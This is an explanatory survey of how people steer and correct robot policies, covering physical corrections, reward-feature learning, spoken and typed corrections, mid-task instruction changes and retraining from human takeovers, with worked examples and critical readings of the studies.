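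*Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2024) proposed a remedy called IODA (Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions). The program records the states from successful runs, and a detector checks whether the current state resembles them. If so, the policy works as usual. Otherwise, the program gives the policy the most similar recorded state instead of the real one. The cup is nearly level in all the recorded states, so its tilt adds about the same difference to every comparison, and the best match will usually be a level cup in roughly the same place. The arm then keeps moving across the flower bed as it would with a level cup, even though the cup is spilling.

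The idea rests on the assumption that people in an unfamiliar situation expect the robot to do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen. In *Imagining In-distribution States*, Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues tested the method with 18 participants, who first watched the arm carry a cup of beads to three places. They then had up to a minute to pour the beads evenly into five containers by turning the wrist. The ideal was 68 grams in each, and the error was the sum of the shortfalls. Someone who put 68 grams in three containers, 40 in the fourth and none in the fifth would have an error of 28 + 68 = 96 grams.

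With the unaltered policy, the arm tended to drift away from the participant once the cup tipped, and the error was far larger than with IODA. A third version stopped the arm's travel whenever beads were spilling. IODA did only slightly better than this version, and the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. Many people learned to use the stopping version after some trial and error. Five of the 18 participants also found a way to use the unaltered policy, by waiting until the cup had nearly reached the far end and pouring while the arm drifted back. People can therefore learn to predict a robot's behavior through practice, so a single attempt probably overstates how much IODA helps.

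Participants whose robot matched their expectations also poured better, and Sheidlower and colleagues conclude that meeting expectations is critical in partitioned control. The correlation alone doesn't establish this. The three versions affected both the ratings and the pouring, and people gave their ratings afterwards, when those who had just spilled beads had reason to say that the robot surprised them. The results with the unaltered policy are stronger evidence. People can hardly plan their own half of a movement if they can't predict the robot's half.

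IODA's drawback is that it works by hiding spills from the policy, which avoided them for a reason. If the owner accidentally tips a cup of hot tea, IODA responds as it does when she is watering flowers. In that case, the version that stops would be better.

A wearable robot hand divides the work in a similar way. The wearer moves the hand into place, and a learned policy closes the fingers around a tool. The wearer then nods to operate the tool and can shake their head at any time to open the hand. ACORD's sliders offer no such way to stop. In *One Body, Two Minds* (Koczy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 44 people used the hand for five tasks, including drilling and scooping ice cream. Average completion time fell from 306 seconds on the first attempt to 235 on the third, and participants rated their sense of control at 5.09 out of 7.

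The researchers compared three versions of the grasping policy. The one trained without varied backgrounds succeeded in 93.6 per cent of tasks, compared with about 84 per cent for each of the other two. Koczy and colleagues suspect that it grasped only when the camera image closely matched its training examples, which forced people to position the hand more carefully. If so, the policy was more reliable because it did nothing in unfamiliar situations. It was the slowest on average, though not by a statistically significant margin, and participants liked it no better than the fastest version.

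### Style controls in newer robots

Sheidlower's later doctoral thesis, *Empowering Approaches for Creative, Intentional, and Informed Use of Robots* (2025), has a broader subject than style. Other researchers have looked for ways to adjust a policy after training, which ACORD doesn't allow. In *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions*, Wang (2025) corrects a trained policy's output during use, without retraining it.

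*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a method that changes some of the main network's intermediate values while a group of drones is flying, before those values reach the layers that choose the next movement. A small second network chooses the changes. The paper tests the method on the drones' speed, their formation and their ability to navigate stealthily around cameras. Designers can therefore add a control that nobody had planned when the main network was trained, but they still have to choose the control and train the small network that operates it.

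Other developers specify the style in the robot's instructions. For *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose model for the company Physical Intelligence on recordings labelled with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. During use, people can instruct the robot to do a fast, high-quality run without mistakes. These labels serve the same purpose as k, but their scale comes from measurements and human ratings, whereas ACORD discovers its scale by trial and error. The people who rate the recordings also decide what counts as quality, and an owner who cares mostly about the handle of one mug may disagree.

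*TacStyle* (2026) lets users describe the style they want in words, such as "slowly" or "forcefully", instead of setting it on fixed scales. The robot learns what the words mean from demonstrations labeled with descriptions. Users no longer have to find the right slider, but how well the robot follows a request still depends on the styles people demonstrated.

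## Pushing a robot arm to change what it aims for

A person standing next to a robot arm can also correct it by taking hold of it and moving it. The most common way for an arm to respond is *impedance control*, which makes it behave as if a spring tied it to a point moving along its planned path:

force = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and B is a damping term that prevents bouncing. Such a robot is *compliant*, meaning that it yields to a push. Once the person lets go, the spring pulls the arm back to the old path. If the robot is carrying coffee too high above a table, its owner has to keep pressing the cup down until it arrives.

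Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) interpret the push differently in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, which includes work from conference papers of 2017 and 2018. The robot plans the path that scores highest on its reward function. If the owner pushes the arm off that path, she probably thinks the path is wrong, and if it is, so is the reward function behind it. The push is therefore evidence about the reward function she would have chosen, and the robot can use it to replan the rest of the movement. This approach assumes that the person knows the right reward and the robot does not, as do formal arguments for leaving people in control.

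### From a push to a new path

The method requires a reward function made of *features*, which are measurable properties of a path such as the cup's height:

reward of a path = sum over all features of (weight × total amount of the feature along the path)

The robot has the features from the start but has to estimate the weights. Losey and colleagues keep a single best estimate, because computing a probability for every possible set of weights takes too long while the arm is moving. In a simple simulation, the single estimate performed only slightly worse than the full set of probabilities.

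Suppose the planned path has five evenly spaced points, all 40 centimetres above the table. The reward function has two features. One is unevenness, the sum of the squared height changes (in metres) from point to point, with a fixed weight of −1. The other is the sum of the heights, with a weight that starts at 0. The level path scores 0, the highest possible score. The owner pushes the cup down 20 centimetres at the middle point.

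The software first works out what path she would have liked. She touched the arm at only one point, so it spreads her push over the neighbouring ones:

corrected path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Here, "push" is a list of forces that are zero except at the moment of contact, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A links each point to its neighbours. With the kind of matrix Losey and colleagues used, the ends of the path stay fixed and the bend tapers off evenly, so the heights become 40, 30, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres.

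The software then compares the two paths and moves each adjustable weight by the difference:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on corrected path − feature total on planned path)

This α is a learning rate, unrelated to the α of shared autonomy. The heights add up to 1.6 metres on the corrected path and 2.0 metres on the planned one. With α = 0.5, the new weight is 0 + 0.5 × (1.6 − 2.0) = −0.2, so each metre of height now lowers a path's score by 0.2 points. The robot then searches for the best path again.

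| Path | Heights (cm) | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Corrected | 40, 30, 20, 30, 40 | −0.04 | −0.36 |
| Replanned | 40, 25, 20, 25, 40 | −0.05 | −0.35 |

After the owner lets go, the arm stays lower than before, and at the next point it is even lower than the path inferred from her push. How much lower depends on α, which the designers choose. With α = 1, the same push would have brought the cup down to the tabletop.

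In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot carrying coffee over a laptop needed more corrections when it adopted the corrected path without updating its weights, because each push changed the path only locally. An updated weight also applies where the person never pushed the arm, such as at a second table further along. If the software keeps the weight after the run, the push is both synchronous and asynchronous steering.

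### Ten people correct a cup

Losey and colleagues compared a learning robot with a compliant one in a study at the University of California, Berkeley, with ten participants who all had technical backgrounds. A seven-joint arm carried a cup in three tasks. It tilted the cup in one, held it too high in another and passed over a laptop in the third. The researchers showed participants the path they wanted and asked them to correct the arm with as little interaction as possible. Each participant tried every task twice with each robot.

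With the learning robot, participants pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's path came closer to the desired one. Ratings of how well the robot understood what they wanted averaged 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the compliant robot. Some of that gap was inevitable because one of the rated statements, "The robot learned from my corrections", is false of a compliant robot. The reductions in force and time are better evidence, but they come from an easy case, since each task had one wrong weight and the robot already had the feature it belonged to.

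Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard push, the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". A compliant arm, by contrast, always returns to the same path.

The method also ignores the timing of a push. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to test whether timing is evidence too. They assumed that the person sees a robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they step in, and trained a neural network to give each moment a lower value than the one before. A second network could use these values to predict the time left until the correction, with an average error of about a second. But all the recordings contained a correction, and the network was given the true goal, so the result doesn't show that a robot could tell whether someone is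 about to intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

### Changes nobody meant to make

It is hard to push a seven-joint arm in a way that changes only one feature of its motion. Suppose the owner's push lowers the height total by 0.4 but also tilts the cup, which raises a tilt feature by 0.1. With α = 0.5, the update would add 0.05 to the weight for tilt. The robot would then start to favour a tilted cup, and the owner would have to correct that as well.

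Losey and colleagues address this problem by assuming that people mean to change one thing at a time. The software puts all features on comparable scales, finds the one that the push changed most and updates only its weight. In the example, height changes and tilt stays as it was. The owner can still correct the tilt with another push.

Twelve people tried both update rules, once when only the height was wrong and once when the cup's angle was wrong too. The researchers told them which rule the robot was using. With the one-at-a-time rule, the weights moved in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. When both features were wrong, the final weights were also more accurate. When only the height was wrong, this rule kept the angle closer to correct, but the robot learned the height less well. This may be because the rule discarded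 the information about height whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it. How hard and how long people pushed didn't differ significantly between the two rules.

People also push the arm to correct the effects of an earlier push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore presents a method that learns from a whole series of pushes. In its example, robot arms carrying a bag must avoid cabinets without squashing the bag.

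### When the robot lacks the feature

Neither update rule helps if the person cares about something that isn't among the robot's features. Suppose the robot has a feature for height but none for tilt, and its owner twists the cup upright. Her twist also moves the cup slightly up or down, so the robot changes the weight it gives to height, which she didn't intend. The cup is still tilted on the next run.

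Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot check how well its features explain a push before it learns from it. The software computes the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, she was probably after something else:

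confidence = k / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

Both k and λ are constants. Suppose the owner pushes with a strength of 10. If she pushes almost straight down, a push of 9 might have lowered the cup just as much, and the difference of the squares is 100 − 81 = 19. If she mostly twists, a push of 2 might have been enough, and the difference is 100 − 4 = 96, so confidence is about a fifth as high as in the first case.

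The robot turns this confidence into a number p between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that a known feature explains the push, and multiplies the change in weight by p. With p = 0.1, the weight for height would move by 0.02 instead of 0.2. Bobu and colleagues calibrated the conversion from confidence to p by recording pushes whose purpose they knew.

In a study with another 12 people, the robot had the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. In those tasks, the new method did about as well as ordinary learning. In the rest, it kept the arm's behaviour significantly closer to what the person wanted than ordinary learning did, and participants noticed less unintended learning. They did not feel that the robot understood them or completed the task any better, which makes sense because it still couldn't learn what they were trying to teach.

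A robot that learns less from a push also gives the person less influence over it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ignore a push it can't explain, or stop and ask what the person meant. Asking seems to give the person more control, since someone whose correction has no effect may not know why. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who pushes in an unexpected way, so the robot might learn little from any correction made by someone with a tremor.

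A robot can also be highly confident in a wrong inference. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, and some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, and from one such path it inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

### Teaching a missing feature

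A person can teach a robot a new feature by demonstrating it. With a method called FERL (Feature Expansive Reward Learning), the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to a spot well away from it. A neural network learns the feature from a few such movements.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that moving the arm away from the laptop may also move it away from the table's edge and change its posture. In their method, the person moves the laptop in a virtual scene while the robot's movement stays fixed, so only the laptop can explain the change. In their test, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid sat next to the laptop. None of the networks learned that only the laptop mattered when they moved the arm, but one did when they moved the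 laptop. They produced all the examples themselves, so nobody knows yet whether ordinary users would find this easier than moving the arm.

It may be simpler to name the laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, presents FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the list of features after each typed correction. Other systems use speech to redirect a learned policy, whereas FLEX uses words only to choose the features and learns their weights from demonstrations. It applies three operations in a fixed order:

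- **ADD** checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, the language model proposes a new feature and writes the code that computes it.
- **GENERALIZE** looks for the purpose behind the correction and broadens features to match. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices.
- **MASK** goes through the features one by one and removes those that no longer matter.

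The researchers first tested FLEX in seven simulated scenarios, one for each combination of operations that a correction could require. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

| Method | Lowest score | Highest score | Score when all three edits were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Lists every feature, then removes some | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
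| Rewrites the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The scenarios were built around FLEX's own operations, so they were bound to favour it. The comparison with rewriting the list in one step is the most informative, because that method could make any of the same edits but was much less reliable. FLEX also makes mistakes. In 105 trials of each operation, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6 per cent of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7 per cent and MASK 3.8 per cent. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six leads to at least one wrong edit. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a newer one might do better.

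In the user study, 12 people each tried FLEX and the first two methods in the table, with a different task for each method. The robot had to carry coffee past electronics, a candle past flammable objects or a bowling ball past fragile ones. Each task had five stages. The objects changed between stages, but the robot kept what it had learned. Participants watched a simulated arm, compared its path with the desired one and typed a correction.

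Participants rated FLEX significantly better than the method that only adds features at performing the task, understanding what they meant and leaving the rest of the task alone. Compared with the method that starts from a full list, only FLEX's advantage in understanding was clearly significant. Participants did not rate FLEX as significantly easier to use than either method.

Participants never corrected a physical arm, because some of the rival methods made it move erratically. After they had finished, the researchers combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real seven-joint arm and found that FLEX, learning offline, had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. This suggests that the participants' wording was clear enough to learn from, but it doesn't show how well people could correct a real arm as it moves.

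FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, which the researchers acknowledge fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, if the owner of the mug with the glued handle types "Don't hold it by the handle", GENERALIZE might extend the rule to every mug in the house. FLEX also ignores how strongly people feel, because it takes only features from what they type, and a request like "Stay even further away from the laptop" is about a feature's weight.

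### Checking and undoing a lesson

People can learn about a robot's plan by feeling how its arm resists them. Losey and colleagues deliberately kept this spring-like resistance in their learning robot, so the arm pushes back while a person holds it away from its current path. When the resistance fades, the new plan goes where the person is holding the arm. The person can therefore feel where the arm is going, but not which feature led to the new plan.

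Watching the robot can also be misleading. In the coffee task, a phone lies next to the laptop at the fourth stage. The robot avoids both, so the user sees nothing to correct, but it has a feature only for the laptop. At the next stage the laptop is gone, and the robot no longer keeps the coffee away from the phone. The list of features would have revealed the problem, since FLEX gives them readable names such as "laptop_avoidance", but the screen in the study showed only the robot's movements.

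Losey's group has also built robots that signal what they have learned. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* describes air-filled pads wrapped around a robot arm that people guide by hand. The robot trains several policies on the same lessons and compares the actions they would take next. If those actions differ, the pads inflate under the person's hands to show where more teaching would help. In another design, the robot asks people to choose between two movements and exaggerates the difference it is unsure about, such as height.

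According to Losey, the group mostly found in its experiments that such signals improve trust and mutual understanding. In its theoretical analysis, the group also identified cases where the signals aren't worth the effort, either because better teaching would hardly improve the robot or because people struggle to interpret them. The pads also can't reveal an error that all the policies share, because they measure only disagreement among the policies. If every policy had learned to avoid the laptop and ignore the phone, the pads would stay flat.

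A person has to push the arm back to undo what it learned from an earlier push. In the worked example, raising the cup by 20 centimetres at the middle of the new path would add 0.4 metres to the total height and return the weight to exactly 0. Real pushes are less exact and can disturb other weights. Participants needed to undo pushes less often with the one-at-a-time rule, but they didn't find undoing significantly easier. The method treats every push as deliberate, so the arm can also learn from an accidental bump.

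With FLEX, people can undo an earlier lesson by typing a new correction. At the first stage of the coffee task, the user mistakenly tells the robot to go near a bowl. Two stages later, "Wait, ignore the bowl now" removes that feature. Reversing a generalisation is harder. If FLEX has broadened "laptop" to "electronic devices" and the owner doesn't mind the robot passing over a calculator, no single operation narrows the feature again. MASK would have to remove it and ADD would have to supply a new one for the laptop, and whether that happens depends on how the language model interprets the complaint. The study's screen had buttons for replaying the robot's movements, but people could reverse an edit only by typing another correction.

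## Telling a robot what to do differently

FLEX lets people change the features in a robot's reward function by typing a sentence. People can also use sentences as direct commands. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) let people correct a two-armed robot by speaking to it, then used the same sentences as training data. A correction such as "Move to the left" therefore steered the robot both synchronously, as it worked, and asynchronously, through later training. Later systems use much larger models, but few show both uses of speech as clearly.

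### From a sentence to a habit

The robot has two policies. The low-level policy turns camera images, joint positions and a short verbal instruction into arm movements. Every four seconds, the high-level policy uses the last few seconds of images to pick the next instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". Both learned from demonstrations in which operators named each skill aloud and then performed it by driving the arms. The operators also demonstrated small adjustments, such as moving one arm closer.

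Suppose the gripper is about to close on the empty space beside a pen.

1. The user says "stop", and then "move to the left".
2. This sentence temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction. The low-level policy receives it along with the current images, and moves the gripper left.
3. The system stores the sentence with the images from that moment and from the two seconds before it, since people take time to react. It doesn't store the arm's movements.
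4. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on the original demonstrations plus the stored corrections. It learns that "move to the left" is a likely instruction when the images look like this. The low-level policy stays the same.
5. On a later run, the high-level policy issues "move to the left" without anyone speaking.

Retraining teaches the robot when to use movements it already knows, but can't teach it new ones. A person who takes over the controls can guide the robot through a new movement.

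The high-level policy also receives only images, so it has no information about who is asking for what. If one person wants extra chocolate in a snack mix and that request enters the training data, the robot may start adding extra chocolate for everybody.

### How much the corrections helped

Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method on three tasks. The robot packed a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small bag, scooped ingredients into a bag to make trail mix, and wiped 12 gummy sweets off a plate.

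| Task | Success before any correction | Gain with live correction | Gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 65% for one item, 20% for two, 0% for three | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
| Making trail mix | 55% for one ingredient, 35% for two, 20% for three | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 85% for getting plate and sponge ready, 60% for removing the sweets | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

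The ranges cover the stages of each task. The robot had never packed all three items before, so its success rate for the whole bag was somewhere between 25 and 50 per cent with live correction, and between 20 and 45 per cent after retraining, without human help.

These gains took little data. For the bag, the researchers collected 2,028 spoken corrections over three rounds, compared with 41,517 labelled segments in the original demonstrations. Those demonstrations already contained corrections, but the high-level policy had rarely issued any. After retraining, it sent the low-level policy commands to open the gripper wider before a second attempt, or to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag.

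The people who corrected the robot had no background in computer science or robotics, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary users could correct a robot too. But these people had also operated the arms to collect the demonstrations, so they probably had a good idea of which phrases would work, while a newcomer would have to learn them.

The retrained robot did almost as well as the robot with a person choosing its corrections, but even that one was far from perfect. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy, which must be able to respond to many different commands. The owner of the mug with the glued handle could say "hold it by the body", but this would help only if the low-level policy had learned that grip or something close to it. The system also can't use pointing or other gestures.

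### Speech that goes through an interpreter

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) kept the two levels but sent the user's words to the high level instead of straight to the low level. The high level, a model that reads text and images and produces text, interprets the user's words in light of the camera images and chooses a short command for the low level. It does this once a second, and immediately whenever the user speaks. The low level is a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.

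People can correct a robot without naming a movement. When a user said "that's not trash" to a robot clearing a table, it put the bowl back down. The robot can also answer aloud.

To train the high level on such remarks, the researchers had another model invent a request that could have led to each recorded skill, rather than collecting requests from users. For picking up a chocolate bar, it might produce "Can you get me something sweet?" This gave the robot a much wider range of language, but unlike the earlier system, the method has no step for later retraining on what users actually say.

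Shi and colleagues measured separately whether the high-level command matched the user's wishes and how many objects ended up in the right place. On the first measure, their model scored over 40 per cent higher on average than GPT-4o in the same role. A vision-language-action model without a high level didn't react to corrections during the run. When an expert typed the commands in place of the high-level model, the low level carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining errors came from interpretation. In the 2024 system, the movements had been the main limitation. The two results are only loosely comparable because the tasks differed and the expert chose commands that seemed likely to work.

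The high-level model learns about the low level's abilities only from training examples, so its reply of "Sure" doesn't show that the arm can do what the user asked.

### What one sentence can fix

A robot's policy may also be *frozen*, meaning that nobody retrains it after delivery. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked which of a frozen policy's failures a bystander could correct. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside the models' training set. One annotator then sorted the instructions that led to failures into four groups.

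| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes "the middle bowl" to be the one in the middle of the image, not of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Picks up a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but grasps too high or pushes too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

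Their method addresses only execution misalignment. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts each clause into an axis, a direction, a size and a time window. On later attempts, the software adds the result to the policy's own output:

executed movement = policy's movement + correction

In this example, the correction starts from zero at 1 second, builds to a downward push and returns to zero at 2 seconds. Before and after that, the policy acts alone. "More" means a peak of 50 to 80 per cent of the largest step the controller allows, and "slightly" means 30 to 50 per cent. This is asynchronous steering because the person gave the correction beforehand, even though it takes effect while the robot is moving.

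Correcting the robot with a written sentence worked best on a real arm whose base the researchers had moved. In each of two tests with a familiar object, the arm went from picking up and placing the object in 10 out of 30 attempts to doing so in all 30. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts. Attempts to fold a shirt and stack boxes failed every time, with or without a correction, because the policy never got past the first step.

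In simulation, corrections turned 33 of the 328 failures on the unfamiliar tasks into successes, although the researchers had written them for only four instructions. The researchers replayed each correction only after a failure and didn't check how often a plain second attempt would have succeeded. For one task, putting a mug in a microwave, they also replayed the correction on all 50 attempts. It turned five of nine failures into successes but eight of 41 successes into failures, so the robot would have done better without it. A fixed correction helps only if the robot keeps making much the same mistake, as it did after the move.

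Kwon and colleagues conclude that the correctable failures are errors of size and timing. Their method partly guarantees this result, because their corrections are pushes along an axis and can't express anything else, such as "the other bowl". A low-level policy trained to respond to words, like the one in *Yell At Your Robot*, could in principle take such a correction.

Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini watch the same failures and write corrections in the same format, but in up to ten attempts it rescued none of them. They infer that people contribute a sense of how far the arm missed and when. However, GPT-5 mini is a small model and had only a simple prompt, and the human corrections came from the researchers themselves, who know robots well. Kwon and colleagues doubt that a stronger model would be enough, citing tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly and got lift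 heights and timing wrong even when it seemed to understand the task.

The software stores the sentence and replays it, but the robot learns nothing from it. A new task or another move of the base requires a new sentence.

### Changing the goal midway

So far the user has mostly wanted the same task done better. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, tested what happens when the task itself changes. Ten policies controlled a simulated arm that carries out chains of five instructions. The benchmark runs each case in three ways:

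- **Base:** nothing changes.
- **Pre:** the robot gets the revised instruction at the moment it would have started on the original one.
- **Mid:** the robot starts on the original instruction and gets the revised one when its gripper is within about 6 centimetres of the object.

All three runs are identical up to the start of the affected instruction, so the difference between Pre and Mid is the effect of telling the robot about the change late. That effect includes having fewer steps left, because each instruction has a limit of 360 steps.

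The policies completed the new task in 77 to 100 per cent of cases when they had the revised instruction from the start. When it arrived midway, their success rate averaged 9.4 percentage points lower, with the ten policies weighted equally (95 per cent interval 3.6 to 16.4). This is good evidence of a loss for the group, but the loss could be small or quite large. Four policies lost between 14 and 25 points, and two lost nothing. No single policy's loss was statistically significant, since each had only 13 to 29 usable cases.

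This was an exploratory result from 230 pairs of runs. Pakdamansavoji also tested the policies on 1,526 further cases each, with hypotheses fixed in advance, but those cases change the camera view, the objects or the robot rather than the instructions, so they can't confirm the 9.4 points. A change to the camera view reduced performance by 5.4 points less when it came midway, apparently because the arm had already covered part of the distance. Timing had no detectable effect for changes to the objects or the robot. A new goal plausibly differs from these changes because progress towards the old object may be of no use. The policies have run only 30 of the full benchmark's 298 cases with revised instructions, so running the rest could give a firmer estimate.

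The robot ignored the new instruction and finished the old task in only 4 of the 38 midway runs that failed.

### Accepting an instruction and following it

Other tests found much larger losses. In *DeRail* (2026), π0.5 completed the new task 90 per cent of the time when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but only 34.4 per cent when it changed after 25. In a second benchmark, based on CALVIN, it succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time when the change came between steps 15 and 21, and 0.8 per cent when it came between steps 21 and 27. A version of the same model lost only about 4 points in CALVIN-MAX. The tasks and training differed between these tests, so no single figure describes how well these models can be redirected.

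The likely cause is the training data. In demonstrations, a gripper close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it. The model therefore learns to treat an image of the gripper near the bowl as a cue to grasp it, whatever the instruction. *ReSteer* (2026) likewise found that policies are hard to redirect where the recorded movements for different tasks overlap little.

In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) traced where the new instruction loses its influence. They kept the camera image and arm position fixed, gave the model first the old instruction and then the new one, and compared the results. The new words always changed the model's internal representation of the text. But in all three models they tested, the words' effect on the movement shrank to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier size as the gripper approached an object. The models still had the skill, because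 they could usually do the new task once the researchers had placed the arm where it approaches the object in demonstrations of that task.

An instruction can thus reach a robot's model and change something inside it even when the robot can't follow the instruction. A user who hears a friendly confirmation may briefly feel in control while the arm keeps moving towards the wrong object.

The method in *Causeway* adjusts the model's internal values until the model itself moves the arm back to a position from which it can begin the new task. This raised the success rate after a change of instruction from 3–26 per cent, depending on the model, to 47–65 per cent. The method needs demonstrations of the new task to identify that position.

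*DeRail* exaggerates whatever influence the new words still have. The software asks the policy for its movement under the new instruction and under the one that is pulling it off course, often the old one:

corrected movement = new + w × (new − old)

The weight w grows as the gripper gets closer to the demonstrated paths of the old task. Suppose the old instruction produces a movement of 5 centimetres forward, and the new one 5 forward and 1 to the left. With w = 3, the arm moves 5 forward and 4 to the left. Because the method exaggerates the difference between the two movements, it has no effect when they are the same. When the instruction changed between steps 15 and 21, the method raised π0.5's success from 5.8 to 54.6 per cent. For the latest changes, success reached only 14.2 per cent.

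Neither method retrains the model. *SwitchVLA* (2025) had instead trained a policy to adjust its behaviour based on how far the current task had progressed when the instruction changed.

The most worrying result is that a robot may not stop when told to. *DeRail* trained a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then gave it that instruction in the middle of a task. The arm often kept moving, and if the gripper was already close to an object, it tended to grasp it. Anyone working next to such an arm needs a stop button that cuts off its movements directly, without going through the policy.

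## Retraining a shared robot from its users' takeovers

When a person takes over a robot's controls, the system can record how the person moves its arms. Retraining on these recordings can teach the robot new movements, which the spoken corrections in *Yell At Your Robot* cannot do. If several people share the robot, retraining on one person's takeovers also changes how it behaves for the others.

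### From a takeover to an update

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, built a typical system, mainly for a two-armed robot on wheels. (They are a different group from the one behind *π0.7*.) It works in a loop:

1. The robot works by itself. A pair of small motorised arms next to the operator copies the arm movements that the policy commands.
2. When the operator touches a grip, they get control of the robot's arms, torso, wheels and grippers all at once. Letting go returns control to the policy.
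3. At every moment, the system logs what the robot observes, the command it carries out, the command the policy proposed and who is in control.
4. After 25 runs, the researchers retrain the policy on the original demonstrations plus the stretches in which a person was driving.
5. They load the new policy onto the robot and start again.

The rule in step 4 comes from an older method, HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). Its predecessor, DAgger, used a weighted random choice at each moment to decide whether the person's command or the policy's took effect. A car would therefore respond to its driver's steering only some of the time, which feels like a delay and makes people steer badly. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead let the person decide when to take over and gave them sole control until they handed it back.

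Kelly and colleagues trained a real car to weave between simulated parked cars. In the test drives, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. They caution that this is too little driving to establish a difference. They also warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't spot danger and react quickly enough.

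### Why a robot learns more from its own mistakes

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well. Suppose that at each step a policy has a 1 per cent chance of straying into a situation that no demonstration covers, and that it can't find its way back. Its chance of still being on course after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. More demonstrations of smooth runs add few examples of recovery. A takeover usually begins in or near one of these unfamiliar situations and shows the robot a way out.

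On eight tasks, Ai and colleagues compared adding 100 demonstrations with adding 100 corrected runs to the same starting dataset.

| Task | Success before | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Hanging up a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |

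In the two simulated tasks, retraining the robot after every 25 corrected runs raised success by only 3.6 points in one task and 10 in the other, compared with collecting all 100 runs from a robot that never changed. Most of the advantage over demonstrations therefore came from correcting the robot in situations it had reached by itself, rather than from updating it during collection.

Leaving the robot's own driving out of the training data can also matter. When the researchers included it, success at picking up simulated strawberries was 10.8 per cent instead of 92.8, probably because the policy was learning from its own mistakes. Including it made almost no difference in the fridge task.

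The comparison is fair in the number of runs, but not necessarily in human effort. Operators spent 72 per cent less time driving in the fourth round than in the first, but they still had to watch every run, and Ai and colleagues did not measure their total time.

### Seeing a movement before the robot makes it

People often take over only after something has gone wrong, so the recording begins with the robot backing out of a mistake. A policy trained on many such recordings may start backing out when nothing is wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), in which the operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds. The plan refreshes twice a second, and the operator can take over before the robot carries out a bad one.

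While the person controls the robot, the policy keeps computing the movements it would have made. The system pairs each rejected plan with the movement the person made from the same position, and training pushes the policy towards the person's movement and away from its own plan. With five corrected runs per condition, average success was 70.3 per cent for one type of policy and 76.9 per cent for another. HG-DAgger, trained on ordinary corrections made without the headset, reached 44.0 and 57.8 per cent respectively.

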